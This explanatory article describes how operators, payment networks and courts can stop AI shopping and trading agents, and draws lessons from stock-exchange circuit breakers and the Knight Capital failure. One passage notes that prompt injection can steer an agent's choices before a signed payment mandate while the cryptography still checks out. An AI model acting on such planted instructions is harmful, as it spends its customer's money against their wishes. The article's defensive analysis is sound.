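# Kill switches and emergency suspension for AI agents in commercial marketplaces

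## Where an AI agent in a marketplace can be stopped

An AI agent is software that takes a series of actions towards a goal on someone's behalf, without approval of each step. Such agents now shop, set prices, trade and sell services, mostly on websites and exchanges that belong to someone else. The operator of the site or exchange sometimes has to slow an agent down, block it or cancel what it has done. Stock exchanges had both kill switches and circuit breakers before language models could make purchases. A kill switch stops a chosen agent, participant or system on command. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically pauses activity when a measured quantity, such as a price, crosses a preset threshold.

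Definitions of an agent differ mainly in how broad they are. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reserves the term for systems that pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) cover any software or service that acts even semi-autonomously for a person or firm, which would probably include a simple price-checking script. The broader definition is convenient for a company that wants the right to stop software from operating on its marketplace.

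An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. The developer builds the agent or the model inside it, the host runs the agent's software, and the operator runs the marketplace. One company can fill several of these roles. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Anthropic was both developer and principal, so it could end the trial whenever it liked. The stakes were also low. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, the same system lost over $1,000. Commercial agents are usually harder to switch off, because different companies with different interests fill these roles.

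A marketplace may be a shop or exchange where agents trade, or a store that distributes agents and add-ons, which are packages of instructions or code that give an agent new abilities. A shop or exchange can refuse an agent's next order but can't stop the program, which runs elsewhere. A store can remove an add-on from its listings, but copies that users have already installed will still work unless the store can also disable them remotely.

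Agent shopping is still small. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites an eMarketer forecast that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from end to end in 2026. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard's chief executive spoke of "early days" on an earnings call. Much of what is known about stopping automated traders therefore comes from older markets.

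### One purchase, from instruction to delivery

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy running shoes for under $120. ChatGPT Wallet is a useful model here because the agent searches and fills in the forms, while the customer approves the payment. OpenAI announced it on 13 November 2026 in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*.

The customer can stop the agent at any time or refuse to pay. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* explains that before each payment, the customer sees the items, the total and the card, and confirms with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects to eventually let customers approve purchases in advance, within limits they set on spending, product categories or time periods. In a survey by the identity company Okta, cited by Digiday, only 31% said they would be likely to let an agent complete a purchase without review. Customers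 who do so will no longer be able to refuse each payment, so they will have to notice that something is wrong and interrupt the agent.

While the agent searches, each step requires a response from a language model, and the model's developer can cut off access. OpenAI both builds the model and runs the agent, but other hosts rent their models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed four large providers of rented models and found that all of them allow access only to identified customers. If a developer cuts off a host's account, every agent the host runs on that account stops, whichever shop it is in. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download cannot cut off the copies this way. The host can also stop a single agent by ending its process, without affecting the others.

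To use the customer's account at a shop, the agent has to log in. Some sites leave that check to an identity provider, a service that vouches for the visitor and issues a token, which the site accepts in place of a password. The provider can refuse the login or cancel the token. Whether it can do so without also locking out the customer depends on whether the agent has its own credentials. An agent with the customer's password looks like the customer, and cancelling the password locks out both. JPMorgan Chase's finance chief complained in October that some agents move money with shared login details, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*; the bank blocks the practice where it can. Walmart announced separate profiles for each agent within a customer's account in October, according to Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić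 za zakupy*. The profiles require approval of every purchase by default and have optional spending caps of, for example, $50, $100 or $200. Walmart could then block one agent while the customer continues to shop.

The marketplace operator has the broadest powers. Amazon's terms let it limit any agent's access at its sole discretion, including by technical means. Agents must identify themselves in every request to the site, must not bypass CAPTCHAs (puzzles that separate people from programs), and must stay away if Amazon has asked them to. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a third-party record of the clause, shows that it was still in the 5 May 2026 version. Amazon added similar duties to its seller contract in an update that PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* dates to March 2026. None of these terms requires Amazon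 to show that an agent caused harm.

Websites also stop agents by accident. Walmart's human-verification checks have interrupted Muse, Meta's personal agent, although Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners and says it did not intend this. Zillow, a property site, has acknowledged that its defences against data scraping sometimes catch agents it permits. Engadget notes that a user cannot tell these false alarms from a deliberate ban. A block can also come from another company's default setting. Since 15 September, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for other companies' websites, has by default blocked agents from pages with advertisements on domains new to its service, though the site's owner can change the setting.

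At checkout, the agent asks the shop to open a session that fixes the items and terms of the purchase. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a protocol in which the agent then requests an allowance valid only for that session and merchant, up to a maximum amount in one currency, until an expiry time. Even before anyone intervenes, an agent that goes wrong can use the allowance to spend only that sum at that shop. In ChatGPT Wallet, the payment network issues a substitute card number after the customer approves. Banks and networks can still decline the charge, and a network can cancel the substitute number without disabling the card.

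The shop then ships the shoes. Amazon generally charges the card only after the order enters the shipping process, and ownership passes to the customer when Amazon hands the parcel to the carrier. Cancelling before dispatch may cost almost nothing, but after that someone has to send the shoes back.

A court can intervene at any point along this path, but only by ordering one of the other parties to act or stop. In August 2026, for instance, a federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity, the maker of a rival shopping agent. The underlying dispute remained unresolved.

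| Who intervenes | What ends | What goes on running |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The task in hand | Orders already with the shop; the customer's other agents |
| Developer | The model's answers to one host, or to all | The host's software, open logins and saved cards; the host may switch to another model |
| Host | The agent's process and its queue of tasks | Orders already with the shop; payment tokens until they expire |
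| Identity provider | New logins | Sessions the site has already opened; guest checkout |
| Marketplace | The agent's access to one site | The same agent in every other shop; the customer's own shopping there |
| Payment network or bank | The charge | The agent, which may try another card or another shop |
| Court | Whatever the order names | Everything else, and the named activity too until someone complies |

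No party in the table can end everything, and none sees the whole transaction. The bank sees an amount and a merchant but not the request for running shoes. Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol to narrow this gap with signed records, called mandates. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) summarises them as records of the customer's goal and spending cap, the agent's selection, and the charge. Merchants and banks can use them in a later dispute, but *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a signed cart need not match what the person asked for. Attackers can also plant instructions in text that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. According to *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026), a security test of Google's protocol showed that this can steer an agent's reasoning before the signature while the cryptography still works correctly. A bank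 that checked only the signatures would therefore not detect the attack.

### From rate limits to platform-wide halts

The mildest intervention is a rate limit, a cap on how many requests or actions an agent may make in a given time. Ansari cites Anthropic's published limits for its model service, which are 50 requests a minute on the first paid tier and 4,000 on the fourth. Software that exceeds such a limit receives an error message and has to wait. A rate limit gives people more time to respond to a harmful agent, but the agent can still do harm within the limit.

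A pause stops the agent but lets it resume from the same point. Suspension temporarily withdraws an agent's or account's permission to act, normally until somebody has reviewed the case. Revocation goes further and cancels the credentials, tokens or payment authority that the agent needs. Lifting a suspension may take one click, but after a revocation the principal has to grant authority again. Model providers use similar escalating measures. According to Ansari, Anthropic's usage policy goes from throttling to suspension to termination.

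A platform-wide halt has the widest scope of any intervention because it stops everyone, including agents and people who did nothing wrong. It is not necessarily the most severe in duration. A shopkeeper whose pricing agent loses its account for a month would have lost far less from a ten-minute halt of the whole market. Operators who rank their tools only by the harm to the targeted agent will tend to underrate a halt, and those who consider only the number of users affected will underrate a long suspension.

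### Stopping an agent and reversing what it did

All of these measures affect only an agent's future actions. An order the agent has already placed requires an override, in which an operator replaces or reverses what the agent did. Amazon reserves the right to cancel orders at its sole discretion, and may do so when it has listed one of its own items at too low a price.

The ordinary routine of an online shop, which *Agentic Settlement Protocol* calls a hold-then-commit lifecycle, leaves some room to reverse a purchase. The shop creates an order, reserves the stock and marks the order as fulfilled once it has confirmation of shipment or pickup. A timeout frees stock that nobody buys, and refunds follow the returns policy. Card payments work similarly. Authorization sets the money aside, capture takes it, and a refund sends it back. If an agent is stopped during the hold, the hold can simply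 lapse. After the commitment, reversing the purchase requires the merchant to cooperate, and perhaps a bank and a parcel service too.

Stopping an agent is awkward between the customer's approval of a payment and the shop's confirmation of the order. OpenAI warns users of its wallet that approving a payment does not necessarily mean the shop has an order, and advises them to check the retailer's confirmation (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*). If the host kills the agent in that gap, the customer has approved a charge without knowing whether the goods are coming. A new agent with no record of the approval might buy the same item again, and the shop may be holding stock for a purchase that will never be completed. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe, includes an operation for cancelling a session, but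 the program that would have sent the cancellation is no longer running.

Stopping an agent partway through a larger task can do more harm. If it has booked a non-refundable flight but not the hotel, its principal is left with a flight and no hotel booking. If a trading agent has bought in one market in order to sell in another, stopping it before the sale leaves its principal with an unplanned position and exposed to price changes.

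In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and asked whether an interrupted system should abort at once, finish the current step, or roll back. The answer seems to depend on what has gone wrong. If an agent has only overspent, the operator can let the current order complete and refuse the next one. If a thief has hijacked the agent, finishing the current step may complete the theft, which would be worse than leaving a transaction half-completed. An operator who cannot tell which has happened must risk either interrupting an order needlessly or letting a theft go through.

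### Triggers, and four questions for every case

A trigger is an event or measurement that starts an intervention. One trigger is a runaway loop, in which an agent, or several agents reacting to one another, repeats an action long after it has stopped being useful to anyone. Another is exhausted resources, meaning that an agent has used up its allotted money, computing time or requests. A third is a detected exploit, the discovery that someone is using a flaw in an agent, an add-on or the platform to steal or do damage. A fourth is a legal order from a court or government body to stop an agent or withdraw a service.

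Operators also act on grounds outside this list. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant from its shop, citing security, privacy and transparency. It had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from the assistant altogether (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Whatever the trigger, any stop can be described by who decides on it, what evidence they use, how much activity it halts, and how that activity resumes.

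Amazon blocked Muse based on its own assessment of the risks, without having to persuade an outside body first. The block covers only one agent on one retailer's site, though the retailer is very large. Reopening, the procedure and conditions under which stopped activity may resume, is now being negotiated. *Amazon dan Meta Bahas Pencabutan Blokir Muse* (2026), an Indonesian news report that draws on Fortune, reports that the two companies are discussing how Muse presents product search results and what happens to Amazon's advertising. Fixing the security concerns may therefore not be enough to get Muse back in, although the commercial talks don't show that those concerns were a pretext. The companies had not reached a deal by 26 November, and according to the report, one would probably need the approval of both chief executives.

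## Trading halts on stock exchanges

Amazon and Meta did not begin discussing how Muse might return until after Amazon had blocked it. US stock exchanges set rules in advance for how far prices must fall before trading stops, how long the stop lasts and how trading restarts. One set of circuit breakers halts the whole market when a broad index falls, and another pauses trading in a single share when its price moves too fast. Both respond only to prices, regardless of who is trading or why. Cutting off a single faulty trading program requires a kill switch, a tool that drew attention after the brokerage Knight Capital lost control of its software in 2012.

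### From the 1987 crash to the flash crash

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost more than a fifth of its value. According to *Critical Market Crashes*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, then agreed with the three major stock exchanges to install circuit breakers. These first curbed program trades, in which computers send orders for many shares at once, and halted all trading if the decline went far enough. Supporters argued that a halt would give brokers time to reach their clients, get new instructions and collect more margin, the money that backs a position bought on credit. Opponents expected traders to sell early for fear of a halt, and pointed out that a halt prevents people from selling when they need to. France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and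 still suffered some of the largest cumulative losses. This is weak evidence against circuit breakers, because the countries that adopted strict rules may have been those with volatile markets.

For years the US thresholds were so high that they rarely mattered. The Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Adjusts Circuit Breaker* describes a rule under which the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) set them at 10%, 20% and 30% of the Dow's average close in the previous month. A 10% fall stopped trading for an hour before 2 p.m., for half an hour between 2 and 2:30, and not at all later in the afternoon. The rule was still in force in August 2011, when Petruno (2011) calculated that the Dow would have to lose 1,200 points to trigger a halt. A notice in the Federal Register (2011), the US government's official journal, calls the halts a "speed bump" for very rapid declines and says that they were never meant to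 keep prices from reaching a new level. By that standard a halt can succeed even if prices keep falling afterwards, which makes success hard to measure.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% below its previous close, short of the 10% threshold, and regained much of the loss within half an hour. A fund manager had set an algorithm to sell E-Mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) puts the sale at $4.1 billion. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., as the market was running out of buyers.

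At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the Chicago exchange where the futures trade, paused them for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none (IFM, 2011). CME built the safeguard to prevent cascades of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price drops to a given level. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices stabilised, according to the official report that Drum (2010) quotes. Slides from the SEC and CFTC (2010), the securities and futures regulators, also date the rebound from this pause. The algorithm kept selling until 2:51, even as the market rose. Prices might have turned anyway, but the timing suggests that the five seconds gave buyers enough time to come back.

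The pause covered only futures, and many individual shares were still falling. NYSE had its own way to slow trading in a share whose price was moving sharply, but no other exchange used it. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' hypothesis that this made things worse. Orders that NYSE held back could go to other exchanges, where there were even fewer buyers. Some shares traded at a cent, and others at close to $100,000.

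After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices more than 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The cancellations protected people whose stop-loss orders had sold good shares for pennies, but they hurt others. A trader who had bought at $10 in the plunge and sold at $35 after the rebound could have the purchase cancelled but not the sale, and would then have to find shares to deliver. Someone who had sold at a 55% discount got nothing back. Because the exchanges set the 60% threshold afterward, nobody trading that afternoon could have known which trades would stand.

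### The present rules

The SEC approved today's thresholds and single-share price bands on 31 May 2012. The market-wide rule compares the S&P 500 with its previous close. The levels and times below come from NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), and the second column assumes the index closed at 6,000 the day before.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Index level | Halt if it happens before 3:25 p.m. | Halt if it happens later |
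|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | At least 15 minutes | None |
| 13% | 5,220 | At least 15 minutes | None |
| 20% | 4,800 | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each occur only once a day, so if the market reopens after a 7% fall and keeps falling, it stays open until the index is down 13%. NYSE's options markets also halt, and they nullify any trade made after the trigger. During a halt in share trading, NYSE still accepts cancellations, and it takes new orders for the auction that will reopen each share it lists. A trading program can therefore withdraw a harmful order before it executes.

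For single shares, exchanges use a mechanism known as limit up-limit down (LULD), which stops trades outside a moving range of prices. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the calculation. It starts from a reference price, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, and adds and subtracts a percentage:

Price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

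For shares that closed above $3 the day before, the percentage is 5% if the company belongs to the S&P 500 or the Russell 1000, a broader index of large companies, and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands. If a large company's share has a reference price of $25.00, 5% is $1.25, so the share can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the percentage for such companies doubles, which widens the range to $22.50 to $27.50.

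The reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%, and each reference price stays in place for at least 30 seconds. If the average falls 1.6% to $24.60, a 5% band allows a move of $1.23 in either direction, so the new range is $23.37 to $25.83. Because the bands follow the average price, a share that declines gradually may never trigger a pause, however much it loses during the day.

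A limit state begins when the lowest price at which anyone on any exchange will sell drops to the lower band, or the highest price anyone will pay rises to the upper one. It lasts up to 15 seconds. If the orders at that price trade or their owners withdraw them in that time, trading continues. Otherwise, trading in the share pauses for five minutes on every exchange. Cboe's *Limit Up Limit Down FAQs* explain that the share then reopens with an auction at its primary listing exchange. The auction matches waiting buy and sell orders at a single price, which is safer than letting the first order after a pause trade against whatever is on the other side.

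In 2025, 10,763 of 97,195 limit states (about 11%) turned into pauses, or some 43 on an average trading day. The 15-second wait evidently prevents many interruptions. The figures can't show how many of the pauses were false alarms, because nobody knows how prices would have moved without them. The committee concluded that the bands need no recalibration, but its members represent the exchanges and FINRA, which run the mechanism.

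### August 2015: a missed halt and 1,278 pauses

On Monday 24 August 2015 the market opened in a panic, and both mechanisms performed badly. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015; summary reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*) traces the market-wide breaker's problems to how the index provider calculated the S&P 500. NYSE opens some shares by hand on volatile days. By 9:35, five minutes into trading, it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists, so the index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest.

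The published index therefore fell by only 5.2%, while SPY, the largest fund that tracks it, lost as much as 7.8%. At current prices, the shares SPY held were down 8%. An up-to-date index would probably have crossed the 7% threshold, but the published one never did, so there was no market-wide halt. A halt might not have been better, because SPY was already above its opening price by 9:40 and a 15-minute stop could have kept the market shut through the recovery. But it might also have prevented much of the disorder in other funds.

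The single-share mechanism paused trading 1,278 times during the disorder on August 24, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Exchange-traded products accounted for 1,058 of these pauses. They are mostly funds that trade like shares and should be worth about as much as the assets they hold. Traders struggled to price them when half the underlying shares had not started trading.

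On August 24, 2015, trading in many funds stopped, resumed and stopped again. The consultancy Cornerstone Research examined 462 funds for the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). Its detailed counts show that 90 of them had at least one pause, though the SEC's covering memo gives 90 as the number that had none. Fifty funds paused more than four times, and one paused 11 times. Among three funds that track the same index, the gap between buying and selling prices was about six times its normal width in SPY and a Vanguard fund, but reached more than 250 times its normal width in iShares' IVV between that fund's two pauses. Trading in IVV may already have been poor before the pauses, so they did not necessarily cause the wider gap, but they clearly did not restore order.

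Narrow limits on reopening prices made the repeat pauses more likely. NYSE Arca, the exchange where many of these funds have their main listing, allowed a reopening auction to move the price by only 2% for securities between $25 and $50, and by 1% for higher-priced ones. Arca admitted in the Federal Register (2015) that these limits were too narrow. A fund worth $60 that had crashed to $45 could reopen at no more than about $45.90. As soon as trading resumed, buyers would push the price towards $60, which could hit the upper band and trigger another pause. SEC staff also found, according to Financial Advisor, that Arca's limits, which were meant to prevent extreme prices, slowed the rebound after the halts.

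The exchanges changed the reopening rules afterwards. If an auction produces no price within Arca's limits, Arca now widens them and tries again five minutes later. Other exchanges could previously resume trading after ten minutes even if the primary exchange had not reopened the share. Under the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), all exchanges now wait for the primary exchange's auction, however long it takes, and for new price bands. If a technical fault prevents the auction, the other exchanges may resume trading no sooner than ten minutes after the pause began, with price bands three times as wide as usual for the first 30 seconds.

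The exchanges also changed the morning's first reference price for shares that do not trade in the opening auction, and now use the previous day's close. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that pauses became more than 75% less frequent after the change. Most of the earlier pauses were therefore probably false alarms, caused by a bad reference price rather than by anything traders did. In December 2016, a commenter on the new reopening rules complained that the rules still did not reconcile the price bands with those on cancelling erroneous trades. Traders in a volatile market could therefore remain unsure whether a completed trade would stand.

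### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the market hit both thresholds. It hit both again on 7 January and closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day. Finance professor Hui Chen, quoted by MIT Sloan, called it "clearly not a successful experiment".

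The two Chinese thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with 13 points between a 7% halt and an early close in the United States. Anyone who still held shares during the first Chinese halt knew that a further small fall would lock them in until the next morning, so they had a good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Wang, Kim and colleagues, also criticizes the two halts, and covers price discovery, volatility and the effects that passed between two classes of Chinese shares. However, China's market was falling on bad economic news that week, so the circuit breaker was not the only cause of the decline.

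The US thresholds had their first real test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading halted for 15 minutes after the market fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. The market closed those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%. Prices ended below the halt level on three of the four days, but the fall never reached 13%, and trading reopened every time. On 16 March, NYSE filed a change to how trading would resume after a 20% fall (SEC, 2020). Under the present rule, trading restarts at the usual time the next morning.

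Chen asked whether it was necessary to pause so often when the market was going through "a major fundamental shock". A halt can give buyers time to notice that a price is absurd, as in May 2010. It helps less when the price is falling because a pandemic has closed much of the economy. But a 15-minute halt does little harm if traders would have reached the same price anyway, provided that none of them urgently needed to sell.

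### The magnet effect

A threshold may also draw prices towards it, which is called the magnet effect. Suppose a fund has to raise cash before the end of the day and would rather sell gradually. The index is already down 6%. If it falls another percentage point, trading will halt for at least 15 minutes, and the price may be lower when it resumes. So the fund sells now. Other holders reason the same way, and their sales push the index towards the 7% fall that triggers the halt. This can happen even if every seller is acting sensibly.

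*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) set out an early theory in which traders who expect a halt bring their trades forward, even when they would otherwise prefer to wait, and this can make prices swing more. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar result with a model of a whole market over time. As prices approach the threshold in the model, volatility rises drastically, trading surges and large falls become more likely than large gains. The paper reports that market data support these predictions. An earlier version (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) found that a circuit breaker tends to lower share prices and that its presence makes prices more likely to reach the trigger. An exchange that uses past price falls to estimate how often a new threshold will trip will therefore guess too low.

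*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also derives a magnet effect from the mere existence of a threshold. It suggests tying the halt to volatility instead of to a price level, which reduces the side effects in its model. Traders would presumably find it harder to tell how close a halt was, which might annoy those who want to know the rules.

Evidence from real markets is much less uniform. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) surveys earlier work and finds no consensus. Researchers observed a magnet effect in Korean shares, but Arak and Cook found none in US Treasury bond futures, where prices tended to turn back as they neared the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) argues for the opposite effect in China, with trading calming as the limit approaches. It also cites a study of the Tehran exchange in which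 institutional investors contributed more to the magnet effect than other investors. That suggests sophisticated traders may be more inclined to rush to exit their positions, perhaps because they watch the threshold more closely.

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different rules. Most of these studies concern price limits, which let a share keep trading as long as its price stays within a set range. A trader can still hope to find a buyer at the limit price, but nobody can sell during a full halt, so the fear of being trapped should be stronger with a halt. Calm trading near a Chinese price limit is therefore weak evidence about a market-wide breaker. Cause is also hard to establish, because when the index is down 6%, many people are selling in response to the same bad news that brought it there, and trading records don't show which of them were worried about a halt.

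Simulations avoid that problem, but their traders are invented. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which some traders followed stop-loss rules. Price limits and circuit breakers slowed a fall about equally well when they used the same price range and time window. Circuit breakers were the better choice only for single shares hit by erroneous orders. The paper also cites a finding that, when a breaker is tied to an index, traders who rush to sell as the index nears the threshold can cause the sharp fall the breaker was meant to prevent.

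The theory seems sound to me, but it shows only that a magnet effect can occur. The size of the effect depends on the rule.

Theory gives good reason to expect some magnet effect, but its strength probably depends on how long people expect to be unable to trade. China's design was close to the worst in this respect, because only a small further fall separated a short halt from a full-day closure. On the four days in March 2020 when the US market reached its 7% threshold, it never went on to reach 13%, so any pull from the second threshold was not overwhelming, though four days is a small sample. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, describe circuit breakers as the standard tool against runs in securities markets, yet "ill-understood and understudied".

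### One price, common rules and a reopening auction

A threshold for halting trading must be based on a number that everyone accepts. *Fragmentation and inefficiencies in US equity markets* (2019) describes how US exchanges send their quotes, trades and halt messages to a central data processor, which calculates the best prices available across them. Without that shared feed, exchanges could not apply the same price bands to the same share. Most online marketplaces have nothing comparable. Two used cameras, for example, are not the same product, and an agent that misprices one seller's goods may not noticeably move any average across the site.

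Every venue also has to stop at the same time. The United States has more than a dozen stock exchanges, but they behave like a single operator during a halt because a common plan binds them and one primary exchange for each share decides when trading resumes. They were not coordinated in this way in May 2010, when NYSE slowed trading while its competitors carried on. Even a joint halt may shift volatility between markets. In Subrahmanyam's model, traders who fear a halt in both a main market and a smaller one move to the smaller market, where price swings then increase.

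The reopening auction needs many buyers and sellers of an identical item who are willing to wait a few minutes to trade. Circuit breakers for markets of AI agents would need a substitute for the auction where those conditions are missing. Stock exchanges face a mild version of this problem at night, when few people trade. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves price bands but no automatic pauses for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., with an expected start on 6 December 2026.

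The overnight bands use two reference prices, the day's close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. For most shares, the lower band is 20% below the lower of the two and the upper band is 20% above the higher. A share that closed at $25 and sold for $24 in the evening could trade overnight between $19.20 and $30.00. If orders keep arriving outside that range, the primary exchange may decide to halt trading in the share, but will not reopen it before the session ends at 4 a.m., when the SEC expects more buyers and sellers to be around.

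## Knight Capital and the kill switch for a single trader

A trading halt stops everyone from trading a share, but on 1 August 2012 only one firm needed to be stopped. Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, flooded the exchanges with unintended orders for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied, describes what happened.

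### Old code on the eighth server

Knight's order router, SMARS, received parent orders from the firm's other systems and split them into smaller child orders for the exchanges. NYSE was due to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight had written code to let its customers take part. Knight intended this code to replace Power Peg, a function it had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code reused a flag (a marker in an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

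Power Peg used to count the shares traded for each parent order and stop when the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the count to an earlier point in the router's code without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The move broke the stop, so if anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending child orders long after the parent order was full.

Staff began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the mistake.

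The seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. Power Peg turned 212 parent orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 per order. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this information to SMARS.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, a natural response when something breaks just after an update. The new code had made the flag harmless on those servers, so incoming orders with the flag set now activated Power Peg there as well. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the trading without any diagnosis. Knight had no procedure for this, and the SEC concluded that Knight's staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a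 malfunctioning system.

Senior staff noticed at the open that a large position was building up in an internal account. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. If these positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much money, but the router had none.

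### Why price limits were a poor fit

Knight did have a price control, which limited orders to prices within 9.5% of the best price on the market. The limit did not apply to the 212 parent orders, because Knight had received them before the open and meant them for the opening auction. Even if it had applied, it would have let through any number of duplicate orders at ordinary prices.

The exchanges' price-based halts have the same weakness. In 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10%. Today's price bands would probably have paused some of these stocks, but the router could have kept trading the others and resumed trading each paused stock after its reopening auction. Stocks that moved steadily over the 45 minutes might not have paused at all. A market-wide halt was even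 less likely to help, because Knight was buying about as much as it was selling and its trades would have largely cancelled out in a broad index.

The fault was easy to see in Knight's own order flow. Whatever the price, a program that compared the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it would have found thousands of trades for a parent order that had already been filled. The SEC criticised Knight for having no such check.

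### Limits a broker must set

US law already required controls of this kind. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their connection. A broker must set credit or capital limits for each customer and for itself, though the rule does not prescribe a dollar amount. Its systems must refuse orders that would exceed those limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The software does this automatically, before the orders reach the exchange.

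By August 2012, most of the rule had applied to Knight for over a year. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded they were sufficient, but the review mostly listed existing controls and did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The controls against erroneous orders were in systems that handled orders before SMARS did, so they could not catch errors that SMARS introduced. This is why the SEC wanted a check immediately before orders left for the market.

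Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not check whether others could send erroneous orders. In its first enforcement action under the rule, the SEC (2013) settled with Knight for $12 million, less than 3% of what the firm lost on the trades.

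### Who can switch off one firm

Exchanges offer a second safeguard that works even if the broker's own software has failed. With Nasdaq's kill switch, as described in a 2020 FAQ, the trading firm sets a daily limit on the value of its completed trades, or of its trades and open orders combined. When the total exceeds the limit, Nasdaq closes the connections through which the firm enters orders and cancels nearly all its open orders. The firm can also trigger the switch itself by setting the limit below the current total. It can give the same power to its clearing firm, which guarantees that its trades will settle and so has its own money at stake.

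The switch acts only after trades have happened, and Nasdaq promises only its best efforts. Nasdaq also counts trades separately on each of its three stock markets, so a firm with a $100 million limit on each could trade $300 million before all three stopped it. Orders that Nasdaq has already routed to other exchanges stay live. Even so, such a limit would have made a big difference to Knight, which built up positions of more than $6 billion.

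According to an SEC document on NYSE's Rule 7.19, a trading firm and its clearing firm can each set limits and decide in advance what happens when trading exceeds them. NYSE can notify them, block new orders, or cancel existing orders until it reinstates the firm. Setting limits is optional, but every order passes through the checks either way, so fast traders can't gain speed by going without limits.

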